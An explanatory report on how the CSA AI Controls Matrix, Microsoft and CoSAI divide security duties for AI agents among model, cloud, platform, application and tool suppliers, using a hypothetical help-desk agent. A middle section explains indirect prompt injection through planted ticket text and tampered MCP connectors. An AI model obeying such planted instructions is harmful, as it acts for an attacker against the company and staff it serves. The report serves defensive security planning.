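# How industry control frameworks divide security responsibility for AI agents

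## What is a shared responsibility matrix, and what is it dividing in an AI agent?

A shared responsibility matrix is a table that divides the security work on a computer system among the companies that supply, build and use it. Each row is a part of the system or a security measure, each column is a party, and each cell gives that party's share of the work. Cloud computing companies publish these tables for their customers, and industry groups and vendors now publish them for artificial intelligence. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, divides 247 control objectives among five roles in its AI Controls Matrix (AICM), according to its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* divides an AI application into three layers (platform, application and usage). The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework,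 V1.0* (2026), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has five layers.

An AI agent is an application in which a generative AI model uses other software, called tools, to look things up or take actions towards a goal that a user sets. Its parts often come from several companies. CoSAI illustrates the problem this causes with a hypothetical chatbot that leaks personal data. The model's maker blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. A shared responsibility matrix is meant to prevent this dispute by setting out in advance who is responsible for what.

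### Controls and their owners

The entries in these tables are mostly controls. The broadest definition in *security control and privacy control*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, is any measure that modifies risk, including policies and working practices as well as devices. For a matrix, the definition has to be narrower. A control is a stated security measure that a named party must put in place and that an assessor can check. "Every administrator logs in with two factors" counts because a company can name the person who must enforce it and an assessor can check that it is done, while "Keep the help desk secure" is too vague.

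The owner of a control is responsible for putting it in place. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing the Shared Security Responsibility Model in the Cloud* (2024), a write-up of a panel discussion, describes four patterns of ownership. Either the provider or the customer may own a control alone. They may also share it, either independently, with each doing its own part without waiting for the other, or dependently, with a handoff between them.

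Patching fits the independent pattern. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, patches its infrastructure, and customers patch the operating systems and applications they run on it. An agent's emergency stop seems closer to the dependent pattern, because neither party's contribution is much use without the other's. CoSAI has the application developer build the override mechanism, and the organisation that deploys the agent write the policy on its use and train people in it. A panellist at the Cloud Security Alliance warned that it can be unclear where a duty passes from provider to customer, especially when several vendors help to operate the same control.

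A party can also benefit from a control without operating any of it. NIST uses the term *control inheritance* when a system receives protection from a control that somebody else develops, implements, assesses and monitors. For example, AWS customers fully inherit the physical and environmental controls of its data centres. They usually evaluate the compliance documents AWS offers rather than inspect the buildings themselves. In what NIST calls a *hybrid control*, one part is common to many systems and each system's owner supplies the rest.

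### Accountable and responsible

Most of these tables also rely on a distinction between responsibility and accountability, which people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. *Accountability and responsibility defined* (McGrath and Whitty, 2018) defines responsibility as the obligation to perform a task satisfactorily and accountability as the liability to ensure that somebody does so. The accountable party therefore answers for the outcome of the work that the responsible party does.

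People usually record this in a RACI chart, which marks each person as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each task. The University of Oxford's *RACI responsibility matrix* (2020), a guide for its own staff, allows only one accountable person per task, gives that person a veto, and has those responsible for doing the work answer to them directly. One person can be both responsible and accountable for a task, as several are in Oxford's sample chart.

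CoSAI applies the rule of one accountable party to relations between companies, where it fits less well. Inside a university, the accountable person can usually give instructions to the people doing the work, but two suppliers to the same agent may have no contract with each other. CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to contracts, regulation and governance policy, so a company that wants a remedy from an accountable supplier has to find it there. CoSAI also uses the two terms inconsistently, calling its scheme primarily an accountability framework and, in the same sentence, an answer to who is responsible. Readers of any of these matrices therefore have to check whether a cell assigns accountability or responsibility.

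### The cloud model

The cloud tables sort services into three kinds, which *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) helped to standardise. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing resources and installs the rest. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system, and the customer brings an application. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application, such as web-based e-mail. The provider takes on more duties with each step from IaaS to SaaS, as the following table, drawn from Microsoft, shows. Customers often wrongly assume that the provider is handling something that remains their own responsibility, according to the US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024).

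| Who secures it | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, network hardware, host machines | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system and runtime | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application code | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| The customer's own settings and access rules | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Data, user accounts, laptops and phones | Customer | Customer | Customer |

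The matrix's rows are layers of a stack, and the party that controls a layer usually secures it. In ordinary cloud storage, the provider's software stores a customer's spreadsheet without treating its contents as instructions. Agents are different because text that one party supplies can change what another party's software does next.

### The parts of an agent

There is no generally accepted list of an AI agent's parts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) uses a reference architecture of ten layers, but seven parts are enough to follow a request through an agent.

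The model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. It can open a support ticket only by producing a request, in an agreed format, that other software carries out. That software is the orchestration layer, which assembles the model's input, runs the requested tool calls and feeds the results back to the model.

An agent uses tools to fetch information and act on other systems. In its transparency note for Foundry Agent Service, a platform for building agents, Microsoft calls these knowledge tools and action tools. Each tool has a tool description, which is text the model uses to determine what the tool does and how to call it. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. The supplier runs an MCP server, and the orchestration layer retrieves a list of tools and their descriptions from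 it.

Data sources are the documents, databases and web pages that the tools can access. Memory is what the agent keeps from earlier exchanges, within one conversation or across many. Permissions determine what each tool call can access. On Microsoft's platform, an agent can query an organisation's SharePoint files on behalf of the user, in which case it can access only the files that user may open. An agent that works through a shared account can access everything the account can, no matter who is asking. The last part is the user, who sets the goal and sometimes approves the steps.

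### A help-desk agent

Suppose company D wants an agent to help its employees with computer problems. Laboratory A trained the model. Cloud B serves it, which means B runs the model on its own machines and answers requests over the network. Orchestration platform C runs the agent. D builds the application on C's platform and writes the agent's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt. Vendor E supplies and hosts the MCP server that connects the agent to D's ticketing system. D's staff are the users.

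D has given the connector one account that can read and update every ticket. D has also added two tools of its own, one that searches its internal manuals and one that resets passwords. Tickets arrive through a web form and by e-mail, so people outside D can write them too.

Suppose an employee types that the office network has rejected her laptop since Monday, and asks whether anyone else has the problem.

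1. D's application checks her login and passes the message to C.
2. C assembles the model's input from D's system prompt, the tool descriptions, anything relevant in memory, the conversation so far and the new message.
3. C sends this input to B, which runs A's model on it. The output is a request to search the tickets for network faults.
4. C checks that D's settings allow the call and sends it to E's connector. The connector queries the ticketing system and returns the text of four tickets.
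5. C adds those tickets to the input and sends everything to B again. This time the output is a request to search D's manuals, which C runs in the same way.
6. After a third pass the model produces an answer. D's application displays it, and C stores the conversation.

Microsoft calls the whole sequence a run and keeps a list of its steps, which a developer can examine afterwards. Steps 3 to 5 can repeat many times, and the employee may see only the final answer.

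### Prompt injection

By the last pass, the model's input contains text from D, E, the employee and whoever wrote the four tickets. CoSAI distinguishes seven kinds of prompt text, including user input, the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool-calling prompts. The model receives them as one sequence. Developers mark where each kind begins and train models to give the system prompt more weight than a tool's results, but this weighting is a learned tendency and can fail.

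Prompt injection exploits that weakness. An attacker plants text, called an injected instruction, in something the model will read, and the model may follow it as a command. Microsoft's definition covers instructions in both user input and external data.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the agent. At D this would be somebody with a staff login, so D could probably find out who it was. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in material that the agent reads, such as a ticket, a manual or a web page. The user may be a colleague who only asked for a summary, and the attacker needs no account with any of the five companies.

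An instruction is an injection if an attacker put it there to steer the agent, so wording alone doesn't settle whether a text is one. A help desk ticket that reads "please reset my password" is phrased as a command, but it is the kind of request a help desk is meant to receive. Microsoft warns that its browser automation tool may execute unintended commands because of "malicious or confusing" instructions on web pages, so text that no attacker planted can have an effect similar to an injection.

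### Tool integrity

Tool integrity means that a tool is what the party relying on it approved or expects. It applies to three things, and each can fail while the other two remain sound.

The description is the text the model reads to decide whether and how to call the tool. If E rewrites the description of its ticket search, the agent may behave differently even though the code hasn't changed. The code is the program that runs when the call arrives. E's connector runs on E's machines, so E can replace the code without changing the description, and D would see no difference until the results changed. The output is what the tool returns, and D expects it to be an accurate copy of the tickets it asked for.

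A tool's output can involve both prompt injection and a loss of tool integrity. If a ticket contains a planted instruction and the connector returns the ticket word for word, the connector has worked properly, but the agent has still received an indirect injection. If someone tampers with the connector so that it adds the instruction, the tool has lost its integrity as well. The model could receive identical input in both cases.

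### Who can see and change each part

The table below shows who has access to what in the help-desk agent. It assumes ordinary commercial terms, under which B sends A none of D's traffic. Contracts vary on whether B shares that traffic and on how much of its logs C shows to D.

| Part | Who can change it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A | A; B holds the copy it runs |
| Model serving and its filters | B | B; D sees the settings B offers |
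| Orchestration software | C | C; D sees its settings and the record of each run |
| System prompt and choice of tools | D | D, C, B |
| Permissions | D | D; C and E for the calls they handle |
| Connector's description | E | E, D, C, B |
| Connector's code | E | E |
| Connector's output (ticket text) | Anyone who can write a ticket; the agent; E | D, E, C, B |
| D's manuals | D's staff with editing rights | D; C and B when the agent retrieves a passage |
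| D's own tools | D | D; C and B see descriptions and results |
| Memory | C's software, during runs; D can delete entries | D, C; B when C includes it in the input |
| User's message | The employee | The employee, D, C, B |

E is the only company that can read the connector's code, and D shouldn't assume that C has tested it. Microsoft, which is in C's position when developers build on its platform, tells them it did not create, test or verify the third-party servers they connect. Other platforms may vet connectors more closely.

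B and C handle nearly all the text that passes through the agent, but they don't know D's business and would have trouble telling a proper ticket from an odd one. D's staff could tell if they read the tickets before the agent did, but D uses the agent partly to spare them that reading. Anyone who can e-mail D's help desk can put text into the model's input, and no agreement among A, B, C, D and E binds that person.

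## How does the AI Controls Matrix assign each control?

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is a spreadsheet with one control on each row. The Cloud Security Alliance marks each control with the kind of company that typically owns it, and publishes separate guidelines on what each kind of company should do about that control. A company such as D, which builds the help-desk agent, needs the spreadsheet to find the controls it would typically own and the guidelines to learn what to do about them.

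### From cloud controls to AI controls

The AICM grew out of the Cloud Security Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), a list of controls for cloud providers and their customers. The CCM has 197 controls in 17 subject areas, called domains, according to the Alliance's *Implementing CCM Supply Chain Management Controls*. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) announced the first AICM in July 2025, with 243 controls in 18 domains.

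The extra domain is Model Security, which includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and controlling who can access the model. The Alliance kept the CCM's domains, but renamed one and expanded some. The supply-chain domain, for example, has 14 controls in the CCM and 16 in version 1.0.3 of the AICM.

The Alliance published guidelines for the current version, 1.1, in June 2026. According to Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, this version has 247 controls, still in 18 domains, and the Alliance refined the wording to match version 4.1 of the CCM. Bregkou also sorts the controls by how fully each of five other frameworks or pairs of frameworks covers them, and the counts add up to 247 every time, which supports the total.

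The Model Security domain predates version 1.1, although Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists it as new in that version. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which matches the earlier version's controls to a NIST catalogue, already has Model Security controls numbered 1 to 13. Bregkou also writes that the Alliance introduced the domain in version 1.0, but in parentheses under a heading about what is new, which may explain the error. The domain has 13 controls in both versions, so the net increase of four must have come from other domains.

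Each control's identifier combines a domain prefix and a number, so A&A-01 is the first control in Audit and Assurance. The table below gives the number of controls in each domain of version 1.0.3, based on the domain's highest control number in Open Security Architecture's listing. The total is 243.

| Prefix | Domain | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| DSP | Data security and privacy | 24 |
| CEK | Cryptography, encryption and key management | 21 |
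| IAM | Identity and access management | 19 |
| STA | Supply chain, transparency and accountability | 16 |
| AIS | Application and interface security | 15 |
| DCS | Datacenter security | 15 |
| GRC | Governance, risk and compliance | 15 |
| HRS | Human resources | 15 |
| LOG | Logging and monitoring | 15 |
| UEM | Endpoint management (laptops, phones) | 14 |
| MDS | Model security | 13 |
| TVM | Threat and vulnerability management | 13 |
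| BCR | Business continuity | 11 |
| CCC | Change control and configuration | 9 |
| I&S | Infrastructure security | 9 |
| SEF | Incident management and forensics | 9 |
| A&A | Audit and assurance | 6 |
| IPY | Interoperability and portability | 4 |

Much of this would apply to any company that runs computers. As a rough indication, Bregkou finds that 104 of the AICM's 247 controls have no counterpart in AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Bregkou attributes 97 of those gaps to subjects that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to general security standards, such as physical security, staffing and business continuity. An agent still depends on these general protections. Someone who steals an administrator's password at C, the company that runs the help-desk agent, could change what the agent does without attacking the model itself.

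### The five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) defines five roles. The table quotes the central part of each definition and names the best-fitting company from the help-desk example.

| Role | The Alliance's definition | Help-desk agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service provider (CSP) | Supplies the "cloud infrastructure that hosts and supports AI systems and workloads" | B |
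| Model provider (MP) | "Develops, trains, and distributes foundational or fine-tuned AI models" | A |
| Orchestrated service provider (OSP) | "Provides AI platforms and orchestration layers that integrate and govern models" | C, and perhaps B |
| Application provider (AP) | "Builds end-user AI applications that leverage models" | D |
| AI customer (AIC) | "Consumes AI services, platforms, or applications" | D |

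D has two roles because it builds the agent and its own staff use it. If D also fine-tuned A's model, training it further on D's own data, D would arguably become a model provider too, at least if it distributed the result.

B is harder to classify because it supplies the machines, which makes it a cloud service provider, but also runs A's model and answers requests to it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) list the security of model serving as one of an OSP's concerns, so B probably has to read two sets of guidelines. None of the five definitions mentions a company that only supplies tools, such as E.

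Most of the definitions also state a duty, but the limits of that duty vary. A cloud service provider is responsible for controls in the cloud services it provides, an application provider for controls in its own infrastructure and products, and an AI customer for controls within its own organisation. The OSP is responsible for controls against the risks of generative AI, and its definition doesn't limit these controls to its own platform. The model provider's definition describes a business but states no duty.

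The application provider is also the only party that the Cloud Security Alliance calls both responsible and accountable. Read literally, this would mean that the application provider answers for the outcome while the other companies only do their work. The definitions are probably just loosely drafted, because the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover every control in the matrix, which would make little sense if model providers had no duties. The definitions are therefore not a reliable basis for deciding who is accountable.

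### The five attributes

Catteddu lists five attributes that the Alliance records for each control.

| Attribute | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | Whether the control concerns AI, the cloud or both | AI-specific; AI and cloud-related; cloud-specific |
| Applicability and ownership | Who typically puts the control in place | A single party, or several parties sharing it |
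| Architectural relevance | Which technical parts of the system it concerns | Physical, network, compute, storage, application, data |
| Lifecycle relevance | When it matters | Preparation, development, evaluation and validation, deployment, delivery, service retirement |
| Threat category | What it protects against | Nine categories, listed below |

The threat categories are model manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive data, model theft, failure of the model or service, insecure supply chains, insecure apps and plugins, denial of service, and loss of governance or compliance. ReversingLabs, a software security company, explains them in an article on the first release. Model manipulation includes prompt injection. Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data, and denial of service means making the system unavailable to its users. A malicious tool could fall under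 insecure supply chains or insecure apps and plugins, depending on how it reached the agent.

Only the ownership attribute assigns responsibility for a control. The others help a company find the controls it needs. For example, D could look for controls relevant to service retirement before shutting down an old agent, or for those that address disclosure of sensitive data after a leak.

A company can't learn much more by combining the columns. Suppose a control has two owners and addresses three threats. The row lists owners and threats in separate columns, so it doesn't show whether both owners must address all three threats or can divide them.

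### Reading a row

Each row starts with the control's domain, title and identifier, followed by the specification, which is the text of the control. The specification of A&A-02, Independent Assessments, is "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually." This is a command that doesn't state who must carry it out. The other Audit and Assurance controls have the same form, with openings such as "Verify compliance" and "Define and implement". The ownership value identifies who is responsible for each control.

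Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a newsletter walkthrough of the version 1.0 spreadsheet, describes some controls as owned by the model provider and others as shared. It calls these entries typical ownership. The entries are defaults, and contracts between particular companies may assign responsibility differently.

A control with one owner is fairly easy to read. For example, an invented row might require somebody to check training data for tampering. The matrix would list its type as AI-specific, its owner as the model provider, and its architectural relevance as data and storage. The control would apply during preparation and development, and the threat would be data poisoning. In the help-desk example, this control belongs to A. B, C and D can't do the check themselves because they never see the training data. They can ask A for evidence that it has done the check,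 but otherwise they rely on A.

A&A-02 is one example of a shared control. The Cloud Security Alliance addresses its guidance on this control to model providers, application providers and orchestrated service providers. Each must hire qualified assessors who are independent of the teams that built the system, and must repeat the assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. At the help desk, A, C and D therefore each commission a complete audit of their own part and don't have to divide a single audit among them.

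Other shared controls are dependent and involve a handoff between companies, so D may do everything it can and still not have a working control.

### Can an AI customer own a control?

The Alliance's public descriptions don't make clear how the matrix assigns each control. Catteddu describes ownership as shared among cloud service providers, model providers, orchestrated service providers and application providers, but doesn't list the AI customer. Catteddu also links ownership to four layers: generative AI operations, the model, orchestrated services and applications, and a customer that only uses a finished product runs none of them.

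Unlike the launch announcement, Resilient Cyber mentions the AI customer when describing who owns controls in the spreadsheet. Its sentence is garbled and could mean that the customer either owns some controls outright or shares them. Most likely, the customer is one of the spreadsheet's ownership values, and the announcement left it out of a short summary.

This matters in practice because companies use their roles to select controls. Bregkou recommends four steps: identify the AI systems to protect, choose the controls that apply to the company's role and systems, put them in place, and check the result with a questionnaire. A customer that chose its controls by looking for its role in the ownership column could find very few or none.

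The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* provide guidance on every control in all 18 domains, so customers clearly have work to do. The guidelines are a better starting point for a customer than the ownership column.

Those guidelines don't always fit a customer's position. The entry for A&A-01, on audit policies, opens with shared text marked as applicable to all providers, and its first instruction is to establish the provider's policy scope. A company that buys a finished chatbot has to work out what this means for a buyer. The companion document for auditors gives a buyer more to act on. For the same control, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* have the auditor confirm that the customer's procurement policies and contracts state its audit requirements for vendors, and that the customer's policy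 maps out which responsibilities belong to its cloud provider.

### One control, different tasks

The role-specific guidelines are meant to specify what a shared control means for each party. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025), released three months after the matrix, contained guidance for each of the five roles. For version 1.1, the Alliance publishes a separate document for each role, so an application provider doesn't have to read advice meant for cloud companies.

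An entry in the OSP guidelines starts with the specification, which is worded the same for every role, followed by guidelines shared by all providers and then guidelines for the OSP alone.

A&A-01 shows how this should work. The specification requires a company to establish audit policies, keep them up to date and review them at least annually. The shared guidelines break this down into six tasks: defining what the policies cover, deciding who approves them, documenting them, reviewing them, training staff in them and setting quality standards. The part for OSPs adds that their audit policies should cover the infrastructure on which models run, the way the service scales, connections to other software, the management of computing resources, and the monitoring of AI services. C could use that list as the table of contents of a policy, but D would need a different list because most of these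 things are outside its control.

A&A-03 requires independent assessments that follow a risk-based plan. All providers should list and rank their AI risks, and prioritize applications that handle sensitive data, make autonomous decisions or face the public. The OSP should also prioritize the security of model serving, the service's ability to keep running, and the separation of customers who share machines. For C, assessing separation means checking that D's tickets can't appear in another customer's agent.

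The other entries near the start of the document add less. The table shows which of the Cloud Security Alliance's implementation guidelines for the first five controls apply to an OSP, in addition to those for every provider.

| Control | Subject | Added for the OSP |
|---|---|---|
| A&A-01 | Audit policies | A list of what the policies should cover |
| A&A-02 | Independent assessments | Nothing |
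| A&A-03 | Risk-based assessments | Three risks to assess first |
| A&A-04 | Compliance with laws and standards | Nothing |
| A&A-05 | Managing audits | Nothing |

For A&A-02, A&A-04 and A&A-05, the section headed as guidance for OSPs repeats the shared text almost word for word, so a section labelled for one role doesn't always contain advice specific to that role. The roles probably differ more on technical subjects such as encryption or access to models than on audit, which every company does in much the same way.

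A&A-05 is the most puzzling of the five, because the Alliance's auditing guidelines give the OSP a specific job that its implementation guidelines omit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* state that, for this control, the OSP must coordinate audits across multiple components and vendors. The auditor should check whether it has arranged handoffs between audits and the management of shared evidence. C would have to find out when A and B hold their audits, agree on what evidence each can use, and notice if some part of the agent falls outside all the audits. Yet the implementation guidelines for A&A-05 give C only the general advice on planning audits, collecting evidence and reporting results, so if C worked from that document alone, it might not learn that it had to coordinate audits until its auditor checked.

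An article from RSA Conference, which organises security events, divides responsibility much more directly. In its division, the model provider validates the integrity of training data, the infrastructure team hardens the deployment, the application provider filters prompts, and the orchestrated service provider applies guardrails as the system runs. Each assignment fits on one line, so a company could accept or dispute it without reading further. The article argues that these distinctions must be explicit because plugins and orchestrators can introduce risks that the model provider neither fully understands nor controls.

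### What sharing leaves undecided

A single list for every kind of company keeps the terms consistent and makes missing measures easier to notice. With the AICM, C and D can both refer to A&A-03 and know that they mean the same specification. A buyer can put the same questions to several suppliers and compare the answers. Bregkou points out that companies already using the CCM can extend what they have. Since August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Machine Readable Bundle (JSON/YAML/OSCAL)* (2026) has also provided the controls in formats that compliance software can read.

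A common list also suits measures that several companies should each apply to the same object. Sam Washko, who heads one of the AICM's task groups, gives the example of scanning model files for malicious content, in remarks that ReversingLabs quotes. The model provider should show after training that the model is secure. Washko thinks scanning is probably even more important for application providers, orchestrated service providers and customers who get their models from others. Making only one company responsible for scanning would be a mistake, because an attacker could replace a file after one company scans it and before the next receives it. The receiving company can scan the file on arrival without waiting for anyone else.

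Ken Huang, who co-chairs the Alliance's AI safety working groups and is also quoted by ReversingLabs, goes further and credits the AICM with "much-needed clarity on control applicability and ownership". The AICM does provide that clarity for controls with a single owner and for those, like scanning, that each company can carry out alone, but much less so for controls that depend on a handoff between companies.

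A&A-06, which covers correcting faults found in an audit, illustrates the problem. Suppose an auditor discovers that the help desk's records don't show which employee asked for a password reset. D knows who the employee is because its application checks her login, but C keeps the record of each run. To fix the fault, D has to pass the employee's identity to C, and C has to store it with the record.

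Under the shared guidelines for A&A-06, each provider should designate a person or team for every audit finding, set deadlines, and coordinate work across model development, orchestration and the application. C and D could both comply by appointing someone and opening a shared file. The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't specify which company leads, whose deadline counts, or what C should do if D never sends the identity. Even if both comply, they could still have a dispute like the one CoSAI imagined for its leaking chatbot.

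Independent audits have a similar gap. Under A&A-02, each company's assessment should cover the components, processes and data it is responsible for, as defined by the scope of its services. C's auditor examines C's platform, and D's auditor examines D's application. What passes between the two could go unexamined, depending on how the companies set their scopes. This is presumably why the Alliance wants OSPs to coordinate audits, and it makes the omission of that job from the implementation guidelines more than an editorial error.

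The Alliance partly answers this. The CCM's supply-chain controls include one on control ownership under the shared security responsibility model, and Bregkou describes the AICM as a superset of the CCM. The companies therefore have to work out among themselves who owns what in each control that the spreadsheet marks "shared". D can use these controls as a list of subjects to raise before it signs with C. For each one, D would want to write down what C delivers, what D delivers, and who acts first when something fails. If C sells only on standard terms, D may have to accept C's existing division of responsibility or do more of the work itself.

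## How do Microsoft and the Coalition for Secure AI divide responsibility by layer?

Microsoft and CoSAI split the system into layers and assign the work in each layer to a party, whereas the AICM starts from individual controls. A company like D can get an overview of its position more quickly from the layers than from the AICM, but it still has to work out which security measures each layer needs.

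### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft groups the tasks in an AI application into three layers. The AI platform layer is the model and everything needed to run it, including the machines, training data and model weights. The AI application layer is the product that people use. It may be little more than a chat window that passes text to the model, or it may add stored context, a searchable index of documents, and plugins that connect it to other software. The AI usage layer covers what people do with the product, along with their accounts, devices and data.

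Microsoft puts more emphasis on user behaviour than an ordinary cloud responsibility table does, because what the user types has a large influence on generative AI's output. Users of older software have to adapt to the functions its designers chose. Customers should update their acceptable-use policies, teach staff how AI applications differ from other IT, and warn them about attackers who use AI to fake text, voices and videos.

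The split of responsibility between customer and provider depends on how the customer buys the service. Microsoft's e-book *AI security and Zero Trust* equates IaaS with bringing your own model, PaaS with Azure AI (Microsoft's platform for developers), and SaaS with Copilot (its ready-made assistants). The table below combines the e-book's list of duties with the fuller account in Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*.

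| Layer | IaaS (own model) | PaaS (Azure AI) | SaaS (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI usage | Customer: user training, usage policies, accounts, devices, access, data governance, checking outputs | Customer: the same | Customer: the same |
| AI application | Customer: design, plugins, infrastructure, safety systems | Customer: design, prompts, plugin settings, safety systems. Microsoft: hosting platform | Microsoft: the whole application, including plugin governance and safety systems. Customer: its own settings |
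| AI platform | Customer: model design, tuning, safety, training data. Microsoft: the machines | Microsoft: computing infrastructure, training environments, platform services. Both: model design and tuning | Microsoft: the model throughout its life, infrastructure, safety systems |

D's agent belongs in the PaaS column. Microsoft's *Adapting security for AI* defines the application layer as software that the organisation develops, which fits D's agent well but wouldn't fit Copilot bought from Microsoft.

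The PaaS column is also the least clear. In its overview, Microsoft says it shares responsibility with the PaaS customer for designing, tuning and integrating models, but then says IaaS and PaaS customers own the design and implementation of both models and applications. In the e-book, the PaaS customer is responsible only for the custom application and its usage. These statements are consistent if Microsoft supplies and hosts a choice of models and the customer picks one and adapts it. But a fault in an adapted model could come from the original training or from the adaptation, and Microsoft doesn't make anyone responsible for finding out which.

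### Whoever performs the task

The table follows Microsoft's rule that security responsibilities generally rest with whoever performs the task. At the help desk, D writes the system prompt, so D protects it from tampering. C runs the tool calls and B runs the model, so each secures the software it uses to do so. This usually puts the duty on a party that can see and change the relevant part, whereas D would struggle to secure C's platform even if it had promised to.

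The rule is less useful for a task that nobody performs. If no company tests E's connector before the agent starts using it, asking who performs the test doesn't identify the company that should have done it. Microsoft's lists of duties help a little, because they name tasks that a customer might otherwise skip. For instance, a PaaS customer is accountable for configuring its plugins, although that isn't the same as testing the code behind them.

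Microsoft recognizes that a provider may perform a task but let the customer adjust it through a setting. If B filters harmful text and D chooses how strict the filter is, B runs the control and D configures it. Microsoft's training material makes the customer responsible for safe configuration, including which users have access, which connectors are on, how the system logs outputs and how long it keeps data. D therefore takes on a duty with every setting that B or C offers. D may not notice this, because a setting left at its default looks like something the provider has handled.

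The table is simple partly because it covers only two parties. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses foundation models (large general-purpose models) from OpenAI, but Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the full application stack, so customers can take any problem to one company. Microsoft also sets out the division in its Product Terms, which are part of its contractual commitments. The Cloud Security Alliance and CoSAI can only recommend a division to companies that sign contracts with each other.

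If C were Microsoft and D also bought the model through Microsoft, the "Microsoft" column in the table would cover the work of A, B and C. The table has no column for a third company such as E, so D would have to make its own arrangements with E.

### Configure before customize

Microsoft advises organisations to "configure before customize" when choosing a service model. It recommends SaaS for an organisation's first AI project and for later ones, because SaaS leaves the customer with the least to design, operate and secure. It recommends PaaS only if no finished product meets the need, and building a model only if the organisation has deep expertise in data science and in the security, privacy and ethics of AI.

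That is true of the number of tasks. If D bought a finished help-desk assistant, the vendor would become responsible for the system prompt, the orchestration layer and the safety systems, while D would remain responsible for its accounts, data, settings and staff training. But Microsoft has a commercial interest in the advice, since it sells Copilot and recommends it by name on the same page.

CoSAI warns that a SaaS customer sees little of the model's behaviour or training data, depends on the provider's safety systems, and may find it hard to change vendor. A company with a small security team would probably still do better with SaaS. D's exposure to outsiders wouldn't change much, though, because anyone could still email the help desk.

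### Microsoft's treatment of agents

Microsoft also has an AI agent shared responsibility model. Microsoft describes its guide to securing AI on Azure as a companion to this model and the general one. According to the guide, the two models together explain how Microsoft and its customers divide security responsibilities for AI workloads and autonomous agents.

Microsoft's staff still use the three-layer table when they present on agents. Ke and Jahnke (2026), in *Secure and Govern AI and Agents with Microsoft Agent 365*, showed it at a conference in June with the same columns and duties. They put agents in the application layer, along with risks such as tool misuse, tampering with an agent's memory, and insecure MCP servers. A PaaS customer is responsible for most of the application layer, so a company that builds an agent on Microsoft's platform takes on most of the work against these risks.

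### CoSAI's five layers

CoSAI's governing board approved version 1.0 of its framework on 26 May 2026. CoSAI presents the framework as an extension of existing three-layer models, including Microsoft's. It keeps the application and platform layers, widens the usage layer to include business and regulation, and adds one layer for information and another for the model's supply chain. Another forerunner of the framework is V. Manral's *Generative AI: Proposed Shared Responsibility Model*, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in July 2023, two years before the AICM.

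| Layer | What it covers | Example from the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business & Usage | Laws and sector rules, governance, policies | D's decision to let an agent reset passwords |
| AI Information | Data governance, access, staff use of unapproved AI services | D's choice of which manuals the agent may search |
| AI Application | The product, its plugins and safety systems, agents | D's system prompt |
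| AI Platform | Model serving, fine-tuning, computing, the software that runs agents | B's service and C's platform |
| AI Model Provider | Training data, model development, model documentation | A's training process |

Requirements start in the business layer and pass downwards. US banks, for example, follow SR 11-7, supervisory guidance on model risk. To comply, a bank might need test results from the team that builds its application, and that team might need records from the platform and documentation from the company that trained the model. CoSAI argues that these dependencies stay the same however a company organises its departments, so layers are a stable basis for assigning duties.

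CoSAI overstates what the older three-layer models lack. It says they don't address training data governance, but Microsoft lists that as a duty in the platform layer. It also says they leave accountability for regulatory compliance ambiguous, although Microsoft requires customers to keep their use of AI in line with rules such as the EU AI Act. A better argument for the extra layers is that Microsoft puts the model and the machines in the same layer, although at the help desk they belong to different companies.

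The new boundaries overlap in places. CoSAI's component table lists user training and usage policy under the information layer, but its description of SaaS assigns both to the business and usage layer. D has to train its staff either way. The overlap matters more to a company that follows CoSAI's advice to appoint a lead for each layer, because two leads could each leave the training to the other.

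### Eight personas

CoSAI calls the parties personas, and one company can have several. The table matches them to the help-desk agent.

| Persona | What it does | Help-desk agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and tunes models | A |
| AI model serving | Runs models and returns their outputs | B |
| AI platform provider | Supplies infrastructure and platform services | B |
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Supplies the software for planning and running tool calls | C |
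| Application developer | Builds models into a product | D |
| AI system governance | Sets security rules and enforces them | D |
| AI system users | Use the product | D's staff |
| Data provider | Supplies data for training, testing or use | Possibly E |

This list fits the help desk better than the AICM's five roles do. It has a persona for each of B's two jobs, supplying the machines and running the model, and it separates D's governance work from its staff's daily use of the agent. E fits the data provider persona only loosely. Its connector supplies data that the model reads, but E also runs software that can change tickets, which isn't part of that persona's description.

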